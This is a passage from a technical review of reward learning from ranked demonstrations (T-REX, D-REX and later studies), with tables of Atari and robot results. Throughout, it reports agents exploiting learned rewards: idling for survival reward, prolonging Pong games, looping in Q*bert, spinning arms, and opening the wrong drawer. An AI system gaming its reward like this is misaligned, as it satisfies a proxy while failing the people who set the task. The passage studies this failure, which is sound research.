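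*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case closer to the Breakout data, in which an observer watches someone who is still learning and sees their actions but not their rewards. If all the observer knows is that the learner's average loss per step eventually vanishes, it can work out the best action. But no method can guarantee that its largest reward error, averaged over time, will shrink to zero, because a learner who settles on the best action provides too little evidence about how bad the alternatives are. The D-REX theorem depends on that reward error.

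The largest error can shrink if the learner's mistakes follow a known pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates converge to the truth and that the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·reward), where β measures how reliably it picks better actions. The ratio of two actions' frequencies then gives the difference between their rewards. If β is 5 and a learner eventually takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, their rewards differ by (ln 9)/5, or about 0.44. But if the learner takes the first action out of habit, this calculation will treat the habit as a preference.

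## Training on the learned reward and measuring the gain

Nobody can check the theory's condition in practice, so researchers test a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's play with the true reward, which the agent never saw. T-REX agents beat their best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games, and D-REX agents did so on eight of nine tasks. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the ranking, because several choices in the experiments favour the method, and an agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat some of the demonstrations.

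### Practising on a frozen reward

Brown and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It limits how much each update can change the policy, then repeats the process with the new policy. The Atari agents trained for 50 million frames, about 230 hours of play at normal speed.

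The reward network stays frozen while the agent trains, so its outputs go uncorrected even when the agent reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations. Training an agent on a frozen reward is also a demanding test of that reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, points out that earlier work mostly evaluated agents trained alongside the reward, which can hide a reward's failure to train a new agent from scratch.

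The ranking loss leaves the scale of the reward open, and a badly scaled reward makes PPO unstable. On Atari, Brown and colleagues therefore passed each output r of the network through a sigmoid before giving it to the agent:

σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

The sigmoid keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1. Every step therefore earns something, so a longer game never lowers the agent's return, however badly it is going. The comparisons could not determine whether an uneventful step should earn slightly more or less than zero, but the sigmoid makes its reward positive, which favours survival.

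Second, the sigmoid can reverse an ordering the network got right. Suppose one two-step trajectory has raw rewards of 10 and −5, and another has 1 and 1. The raw returns are 5 and 2, so the first trajectory ranks higher. After the sigmoid, the returns are about 1.01 and 1.46, so training favors the second.

Brown and colleagues found that the bonus for surviving in D-REX led some agents to sit at the start screen and collect small rewards almost indefinitely, unless the ranking included recordings of an idle player at the bottom.

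On the robot tasks, the T-REX agent instead received the average of the five networks' rescaled outputs, minus the simulator's penalty on joint forces. This hand-written part of the objective discourages some violent movements that the learned reward might have allowed.

### T-REX on eight games and three robots

In the Atari experiments, each agent learned from 12 games ranked by true score. The cloning method in the comparison, Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO), has no access to the demonstrator's actions. It uses random play to learn which action leads from one state to the next, uses this to infer the demonstrator's actions, and then clones them. GAIL received the actions. The table gives true scores.

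| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
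| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on four games, although its Q*bert score relies on a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. On Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls and rescues people, T-REX scored zero. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

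GAIL is a weak baseline because earlier work had already found that methods of its kind fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. The comparison with the system that used about 3,400 queries during training is more informative. That system's demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, yet T-REX scored higher on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, three of the seven games both were tested on. On Hero, the other system scored 35,000 points, well below its best demonstration of 99,320 but far above zero.

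For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues measured distance travelled. They grouped the demonstrations into overlapping stages, with better demonstrations in later stages. "Time order" means they ranked the demonstrations by when the learning program produced them. The last column shows results for an agent trained with PPO on the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | BCO | GAIL | True reward |
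|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
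| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

An agent can beat the demonstrator and still be far from good. With the true ranking, T-REX covered 63% to 99% of the distance possible with the true reward on Hopper, 24% to 72% on HalfCheetah, and only 3% to 4% on Ant. In the second Ant stage, the demonstrations were much better than in the first but the agent hardly improved, so it fell from 54.64 to 7.34, and plain cloning did better there.

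The HalfCheetah agents also kept the demonstrator's style. The earliest demonstrations show a robot that crawls, and the agent trained on them also crawls, but faster. The agent trained on the last stage of demonstrations, in which the robot is beginning to walk upright, learned a nearly optimal gait.

On Hopper, GAIL beat the best demonstration at every stage without using a ranking, so success there is weak evidence that rankings are the reason an agent outperforms its demonstrator.

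### D-REX and its worst games

D-REX produced its own ranking by adding noise to a clone. Its demonstrations came from different snapshots than T-REX's, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable. In the table, "+1 per step" is an agent trained with PPO to survive, without demonstrations or a learned reward. The last two columns give the lowest single score.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL | +1 per step | Worst demonstration | Worst D-REX game |
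|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | | | |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | −115.9 | 85.2 | | | |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 5,583.5 | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 | 17 | 62 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −5 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 | 575 | 7,675 |
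| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 1 | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 624 | 190 | 575 |

D-REX clearly failed only on Pong, where its agent lost by 9.5 points on average, while the demonstrator won by 3.7 and the clone by 8.6. Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration on Atari, excluding Q*bert. That average includes a 168% loss on Pong, although percentages mean little for a score that can be negative. Without Pong, the average gain is 81%.

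The agent's worst results are more impressive than its averages. On six of the seven Atari games, its worst result was better than the demonstrator's worst, and on five it was better than the demonstrator's best. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence of safer behaviour, but the sample is small. An agent that fails badly in one episode out of 100 has an 82% chance of showing no such failure in 20 episodes. These 20 episodes also come from the most successful of three training runs, so they exclude any bad failures in the other two.

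### How much of the gain is survival?

Most Atari games give more points to a player who survives longer, and the sigmoid also rewards the agent for surviving. Training an agent on a constant reward of +1 per step tests how much of D-REX's gain could come from survival alone. This agent beat the best demonstration on three of the six Atari games where D-REX did, and its improvement was 67% as large as D-REX's on Beam Rider, 75% on Q*bert and 28% on Breakout.

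Enduro and Seaquest give the opposite result. In both games a player can prolong the episode as long as desired by doing nothing, so the survival agent scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. D-REX scored 247.9 and 801, which means its reward carried information about the task that a survival bonus lacks. Space Invaders falls in between, since the survival agent beat the average demonstration but not the best one.

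The survival agent uses no demonstrations, so its scores are also a rough baseline for T-REX, which trained with PPO for the same number of frames. T-REX did much better than the survival agent on Breakout, with 221.3 points against 68.9. On Beam Rider it did worse, with 3,335.7 against 5,583.5, even though it scored 2.5 times as high as its best demonstration.

### Plots of predicted against true return

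An extrapolation plot tests the learned reward before any agent trains on it. Each dot is one trajectory, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its return under the learned reward, rescaled to the same range, on the vertical axis. Some dots are the demonstrations, and others are better trajectories that the reward network never saw. Brown and colleagues took these from PPO agents trained for longer on the true reward.

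If the dots keep rising beyond the best demonstration, the reward correctly ranks good play it has not seen. If they level off there, the agent has little incentive to improve further. If they scatter, a higher learned return is weak evidence of actual success.

In the T-REX plots, the dots rose well beyond the demonstrations for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and the agents beat the demonstrator on all five games. The Space Invaders network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had shown. The plots for Hero, Pong and Q*bert looked poor. The agent failed on Hero, but the agents for Pong and Q*bert still outscored their best demonstrations. In this small sample, good plots predicted success more reliably than poor plots predicted failure.

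*Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies T-REX to network traffic and reduces the comparison to a correlation between predicted and true reward.

 

The load-balancing study found that T-REX's usual way of sampling snippets mislabels about 35% of the pairs. A different sampling rule cut this to 13%. The new rule gave lower correlations on the training trajectories but higher ones on unseen trajectories, so a close fit to the demonstrations was misleading.

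Extrapolation plots can make a learned reward look better than it is. The better trajectories come from agents that were trained on the true reward, so the plot leaves out odd behaviour that might score high only on the learned one. Also, where longer games earn more points, even a constant positive reward per step produces a rising line. Drawing the plot requires the true reward, but someone without it could rank a few new recordings and check whether the learned reward puts them in the same order.

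### How wrong can the ranking be?

The evidence that T-REX tolerates about 15% incorrectly ranked pairs comes from the first Hopper stage, where nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so 15% is only about five pairs. Over nine runs at each error level, performance declined gradually as the errors increased.

Labels from Mechanical Turk are a harder test. The main text of the T-REX paper reports their accuracy as 63% to 88%, but its appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro.

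| Game | Labelled pairs | Correct | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
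| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

Ranking accuracy alone doesn't predict the agent's score. The workers ordered 34 pairs correctly on both Beam Rider and Enduro, only a few more than expected by chance. The Beam Rider agent still did as well as with a perfect ranking, while the Enduro agent scored almost nothing. The survival control suggests that this is because staying alive earns thousands of points on Beam Rider and none on Enduro, so a nearly random ranking does much less harm on Beam Rider. Seaquest is better evidence that T-REX can use imperfect human judgement, because survival earns almost nothing there and the agent still beat the best demonstration.

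On Breakout and Q*bert, the crowd's labels led to higher scores than the true ranking did. Scores probably vary this much between training runs, so the worse labels are unlikely to be the cause, and small differences in these tables are hard to interpret.

Ranking by time gave better results than the true ranking on four of the eight robot datasets and worse results on the other four. Each ranking beat the best demonstration on seven datasets.

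### Novice human players

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on the human games from the Atari archive, whose players were novices.

| Game | Best human game | Average human game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

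Like Hero, the two games where the method failed require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. A reward that scores each screen separately may not capture the value of a detour for a key, and PPO may never find the key by trial and error even if the reward is right. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

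This experiment used human play but ranked it by the true score, while the crowd experiment used human rankings of a program's play. Brown and colleagues did not test human play and human rankings together, although the method is meant for that situation.

### Partly trained demonstrators and the best of three runs

Most of the demonstrators were early versions of the same kind of agent that T-REX and D-REX later trained. The T-REX robot demonstrations, for instance, came from the first 64,000 simulation steps of a PPO run, so PPO was already known to be able to improve on them, given a suitable reward. The experiments show that a reward fitted to a few ranked attempts can often sustain that improvement. They provide less evidence about demonstrators whose mistakes differ from those a learning program makes as it improves.

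The Atari scores and all the D-REX scores also come from the best of three PPO runs, chosen by true score. A user without the true reward couldn't make that choice. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The T-REX robot results avoid this problem because they are averages over five runs.

A small student project shows how much reporting only the best of several runs can raise a result. In *Analysis Of T-REX Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Provided Natural Data*, Penson guided an agent by hand through small grid worlds, ranked the attempts by the number of actions they took, and published the result of every run. In a room where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, ten runs with ten demonstrations produced returns from 0 to 0.934, with an average of 0.359. Reporting the best of three randomly chosen runs would have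 given about 0.69 on average.

Penson found that T-REX worked reliably only in an empty room, where the average return rose from 0.687 with four demonstrations to 0.947 with ten. In one of the two harder rooms, which had moving obstacles, the average return reached 0.051. Every demonstration had reached the goal, so the agents in the harder rooms usually did worse than the person they learned from.

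### Results from other researchers

Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick (2020), in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, had less success than Brown and colleagues with T-REX on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They fitted rewards to between 9 and 1,000 demonstrations and tested them on unseen levels. The better of two snippets often received the higher learned reward, but the correlation between learned and true rewards was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. In exploratory runs, agents trained on the learned rewards played very badly.

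Plots of the learned reward suggested a reason. It was negative at the start of a game and rose steadily, whatever happened on the screen. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that the network was recognizing late moments, perhaps from the background, and that T-REX mostly teaches agents to survive. D-REX's results on Enduro and Seaquest contradict the point about survival as a general claim. The project was also unfinished, and they did not rule out a programming error. But the learned rewards improved considerably when they replaced the trajectory rankings with the true rewards of the snippets, so the noisy snippet labels were probably part of the problem.

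Researchers still use T-REX as a component and as a baseline. *TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX's reward fitting for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored data without new attempts. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative recent comparison. Its own method, which needs no ranking in its basic form, trains the agent to do at least as well as the demonstrations on each of several listed measures, such as speed of descent or tilt. The paper gives every method 100 demonstrations per task and averages the results over three runs instead of picking the best.

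| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with listed costs | Shah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human play | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

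Standard T-REX beat the average demonstration on three of the five tasks with synthetic demonstrations, but it beat the best one only on cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. These demonstrations vary more in quality than those in the original experiments, so the best one is harder to beat. On human play, T-REX did far worse than the people it learned from. The averages come from demonstrations that Shah and colleagues held back for testing, and the best scores come from the full sets.

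When T-REX had to build its reward from the listed costs instead of learning its own features, it succeeded on the synthetic lunar-lander task, where it had failed before, and doubled its score on Hopper. The ranking evidently contained enough information on those tasks, and the network had learned the wrong features from it. T-REX still failed, even with the listed costs, on Walker2d and the human lunar-lander games. Shah and colleagues did little tuning for any method, so a specialist might get better results from T-REX.

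They also checked how often an agent did at least as well as a demonstration on every listed cost at once. On cartpole, standard T-REX did this only 4% as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, and on the other four synthetic tasks it never did. The cartpole agent kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrator.

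## How agents exploit a reward learned from rankings

A reward network can learn the wrong features even from a usable ranking, as T-REX did on the lunar-lander task. It may give weight to features that accompany success in the demonstrations but aren't part of it. This does little harm when the reward is only used to rank recordings, but an agent trained on the reward can raise its score by increasing those features without playing any better.

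### Small weights and large values

Suppose the learned reward is w·x + v·z, where the demonstrator cares about x but not z. If x and z rise together in the demonstrations, the network can fit the rankings without setting v to zero. The agent then receives v for every unit of z, regardless of x.

Progress toward many goals is bounded. A robot arm, for example, can't get closer to its target than zero distance. Elapsed time and joint speed have no such natural limit, so even a tiny weight v on a feature z of this kind can dominate the return once the agent raises z far enough. No ranked trajectory contains such values of z, so the rankings provide no evidence against the reward there.

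In the earlier example, three trajectories lasted 100, 200 and 300 steps and scored 2, 4 and 6 points. A reward of 0.02 per step gives them the same returns as a reward of 1 per point, so it explains their ranking equally well. In the Atari game Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. At 0.02 per step, that player would earn a return of about 2,000 without scoring a point.

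Someone who notices this might add an idle trajectory of 500 steps and no points to the bottom of the ranking. If a point is worth 1 and a step is worth b, the worst original demonstration still has to beat the idle one:

2 + 100b > 500b

This holds for any b below 0.005. At b = 0.004, the reward ranks all four trajectories correctly, but 99,994 idle steps earn 400, compared with 7.2 for the best demonstration. The long idle game would score less than that demonstration only if b were below 0.00006, about 80 times lower than the ranking requires.

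Minimizing the ranking loss can make b lower than the inequality requires. If the point weight stays at 1 and the loss compares whole trajectories, the loss is lowest at b ≈ −0.0015, which discourages idling. But on Atari, T-REX usually compares snippets of equal length, so a constant per-step reward like b cancels out. The idle recording then only trains the network to score idle screens below busy ones, and the sigmoid applied afterwards keeps even the lowest scores above zero. If the reward for an idle screen is 0.01 per step, 99,994 idle steps total about 1,000, while 1,000 steps of good play at 0.9 each total only 900.

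Discounting limits the benefit of very long games. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 0.02 per step has a discounted return of only 2. But an agent rewarded only for how long it plays still gains nothing by scoring, and it risks losing future reward with any move that might end the game.

### Agents that do nothing

To stop D-REX agents from sitting at the start screen, Brown and colleagues made four recordings per game of a player doing nothing for 500 steps, and ranked them below everything else. This fix addresses only an exploit that someone has already thought of, and it depends on a person knowing that inaction is bad. They note that inaction may be the best choice in extremely risky situations.

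*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) measured how much reward a policy can get by doing nothing. Its method, Bayesian REX, samples many plausible rewards from the same kind of ranking instead of fitting just one. For each of four partly trained agents and a policy that never acts, the researchers averaged the return over the sampled rewards. The table compares the best of the four agents with the idle policy.

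| Game and policy | Average learned return | True score | Steps | Learned return per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best agent | 57.6 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 0.0194 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994 | 0.0010 |
| Breakout, best agent | 13.9 | 41.2 | 1,021 | 0.0136 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 0 | 7,000 | 0.0059 |

The learned rewards are correctly higher for a step of play than for an idle step. In Beam Rider, an idle step earns about a nineteenth as much as a step of play, but the idle game lasts 34 times as long, so the idle policy has the higher average return. A pessimistic bound on the return did show that this policy was risky.

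Agents sometimes learn to play well even when the learned reward can be exploited. Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 5,504.7 on Beam Rider and 390.7 on Breakout, far above the best demonstrations. On Breakout, good play also earned more learned reward than idling. An agent trained on the single most probable reward had an average learned return of 98.2, more than twice that of the idle policy.

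### Long games of Pong and a loop in Q*bert

In Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the scoring rules may explain why. The demonstrator lost every ranked game by at least 6 points. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a 21–0 loss takes 21 rallies and a 21–15 loss takes 36. Among these losses, a better score therefore meant a longer game.

Once the agent starts winning, longer games mean worse results, because a 21–0 victory takes only 21 rallies, the same as a 0–21 defeat. A reward for game length is highest when the score is 21–20, whoever wins. The T-REX agent lost by 2 points on average, and a defeat by 2 takes 40 of the 41 possible rallies. The reward helped the agent improve on heavy defeats but gave it little incentive to win.

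In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while a snake called Coily chases the player. Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX agent had a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring Coily into jumping off the edge. The D-REX agent used what they call a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

An agent exploits a learned reward when it scores high on that reward but low on the true one. Researchers use the game's own score as the true reward, and the Q*bert agents scored high on it, so by this definition they did not exploit the learned reward. The flaw is in the game's score, because agents can raise it by exploiting the game itself. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents directly on the scores of eight Atari games, using evolution strategies, which try random variations of a policy and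 combine the best. Their agents also found ways to exploit Q*bert, including a bug in the game. One of the three final policies averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

But the T-REX agent more likely learned the trick because it keeps the game going than because the learned reward predicted points. The reward network was not given the score, and its plot for Q*bert showed poor extrapolation. An agent rewarded only for survival reached about three quarters of D-REX's score on Q*bert. If the learned rewards also mainly rewarded survival, then Q*bert resembles Pong, except that Q*bert happens to award points for the resulting behaviour. A person who wanted the pyramid completed might still consider that behaviour a failure, which the score would not show.

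### Accurate rewards and useless agents

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, studied such failures systematically. They call the problem reward misidentification: the learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but an agent that maximizes it behaves badly. Their three main tasks used simulated robots:

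- **Reacher:** a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target.
- **Feeding:** a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth.
- **Itch scratching:** a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

They trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20 percentage points. This produced sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories. They compared every pair within a set by true return, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They then fitted a reward network with two hidden layers to these comparisons, using the same loss as T-REX, and trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

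In one respect this is easier than T-REX's task. The data included the expert's own trajectories without added noise, so the reward only had to lead the agent back to behaviour already in the data, rather than extrapolate beyond the demonstrations. The reward network also received every quantity needed to calculate the true reward.

These are the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three runs. "Expert" is the agent trained on the true reward.

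| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, expert | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| True return, learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, expert | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned return, learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, expert | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

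The last two rows rule out failed training as the explanation, because the new agent had a higher return than the expert under the learned reward on all three tasks. If reinforcement learning had failed to maximize that reward, the expert would probably have had the higher return. The network's accuracy on 1,770 unseen comparisons, from 60 separate trajectories, also shows that it had not just memorized its training data.

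The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, faster rotation was weakly correlated with higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then spun faster than anything in the data and got more reward from spinning than it could have at the target. The same network correctly scored a folded, non-spinning arm below one that reached the target.

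In Feeding, the network had to learn that the spoon should be close to the mouth. In nearly all the trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions predicted success about as well as the distance did. But the signed difference keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth. The agent learned to move the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

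The scratching agent had a similar positioning error and also turned the last section of its arm in circles, because the network overweighted two joint actions.

More comparisons helped on only one of the tasks. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.603. In Reacher, the success rate rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In itch scratching, the success rate stayed below 0.02. Additional pairs of the same kind do not show what happens when an arm spins at full speed. Tien and colleagues also tried a penalty for leaving the training data and further comparisons of the agent's behaviour, but neither solved the problem.

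### What makes misidentification worse

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward network also received joint angles, rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. The agent's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these irrelevant inputs that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because there the network learned the wrong effect for a feature that does matter.

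In another test on Feeding, the reward network received no information about what happened to the food. The resulting agent brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the network had this information, the success rate was 97.3%, higher than in the main experiment, which used a different configuration. An agent with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

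A reward network can fail to learn a cause that combines several inputs. In a robot scratching task used by Tien and colleagues, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the measurements but did not learn this rule, even with more data and more capacity. Performance rose sharply when they added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. Supplying such an input, however, requires much of the work of designing a reward.

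**Wrong labels.** Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- one who chooses by the Bradley-Terry probabilities and so confuses trajectories of similar quality;
- one who gives more weight to the end of a trajectory;
- one who skips pairs in which both attempts are poor;
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance dropped. The drop was severe even with the first kind of judge, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and adding more data with the same share of errors made the agents worse. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper, but this evidently doesn't hold for tasks with more ways to mislead the network.

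Steadily enlarging the network helped only in Feeding, with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far some of these rewards were from the true one. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states used to compute it. They computed it once on the states in the ranked trajectories and once on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning.

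| Learned reward | Distance on ranked trajectories | Distance during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, imperfect labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward that looked better on the ranked trajectories was worse in the states the agents visited. Choosing a reward by its accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore select the wrong one. In the experiments with imperfect judges, rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse agents than rewards that were fitted to less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

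### Why HalfCheetah mostly escapes

On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot should run forward, the same procedure misidentified the reward only with the smallest dataset. With 780 comparisons, the agent's return under the learned reward was 1,608 and the expert's was 1,101, although the expert's true return was more than twice the agent's.

With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward gave the expert and the agent nearly equal returns. With 52,326, the largest dataset, it gave the expert 816 and the agent 191. The agent still performed poorly, but here the cause was reinforcement learning: the reward favoured the expert's behaviour, and the agent had not learned it.

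Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends essentially on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. More speed is always better, so there is no target to overshoot. T-REX's robot experiments all used tasks that reward moving forward as fast as possible, so their success provides little evidence about how T-REX would perform on tasks where the robot has to stop in the right place.

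### Learning the wrong goal

The Reacher agent accomplished nothing useful, but a confused reward can also produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to test for this. They planted a misleading clue in the data and fitted each reward before training an agent on it.

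In three of the tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In the recordings, agents that went straight to the goal stopped there, so still water became a sign of success. An agent trained on a reward for still water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

In the other three tasks, the clue is a location or a colour. For example, most keys the agent should fetch are yellow during training, but keys can be any colour in the test.

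The results varied greatly between runs. On a task where the agent also has to avoid lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti found that the main difference between methods was how often the agent learned the misleading goal. The average therefore combines runs where the agent succeeded with runs where it pursued the wrong goal.

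The proposed method, IMPEC, chooses which recordings a person should rank next and inserts each into a complete ordering. T-REX also uses a complete ordering, but it can't choose the recordings. IMPEC raised the average on the lava task to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. The statistical evidence across the tasks is fairly weak, and all methods did badly on a task where the agent had to find the right door.

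The same thing happens with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to find the odd one out among five foods. If four of the five are always fruits in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" gives the right answer to every training question. On other kinds of food, the model often did no better than chance (20%). A second model, also trained on unlabelled examples of the new foods, learned the correct rule.

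One response is to ask people for the reason behind each preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this and uses a loss that encourages the reward to depend on the stated reason, which significantly reduced confusion from distractors. A reason such as "it reached the target" would give the Reacher network information it did not learn from 52,326 choices without reasons.

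### Success and failure can rise together

Anyone watching the agents that Tien and colleagues trained would have noticed the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that is easier to miss because the success rate improves at the same time. They started with a robot policy that sometimes opened the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further on scores from Robometer, the general reward model that combines comparisons with estimates of progress. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own signal for completing the task.

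| | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: right drawer | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate, but it also made the robot open the wrong drawer far more often. On the real robot, this happened nearly three times as often as before. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same two effects in simulation.

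Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognize because the robot had made little progress. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

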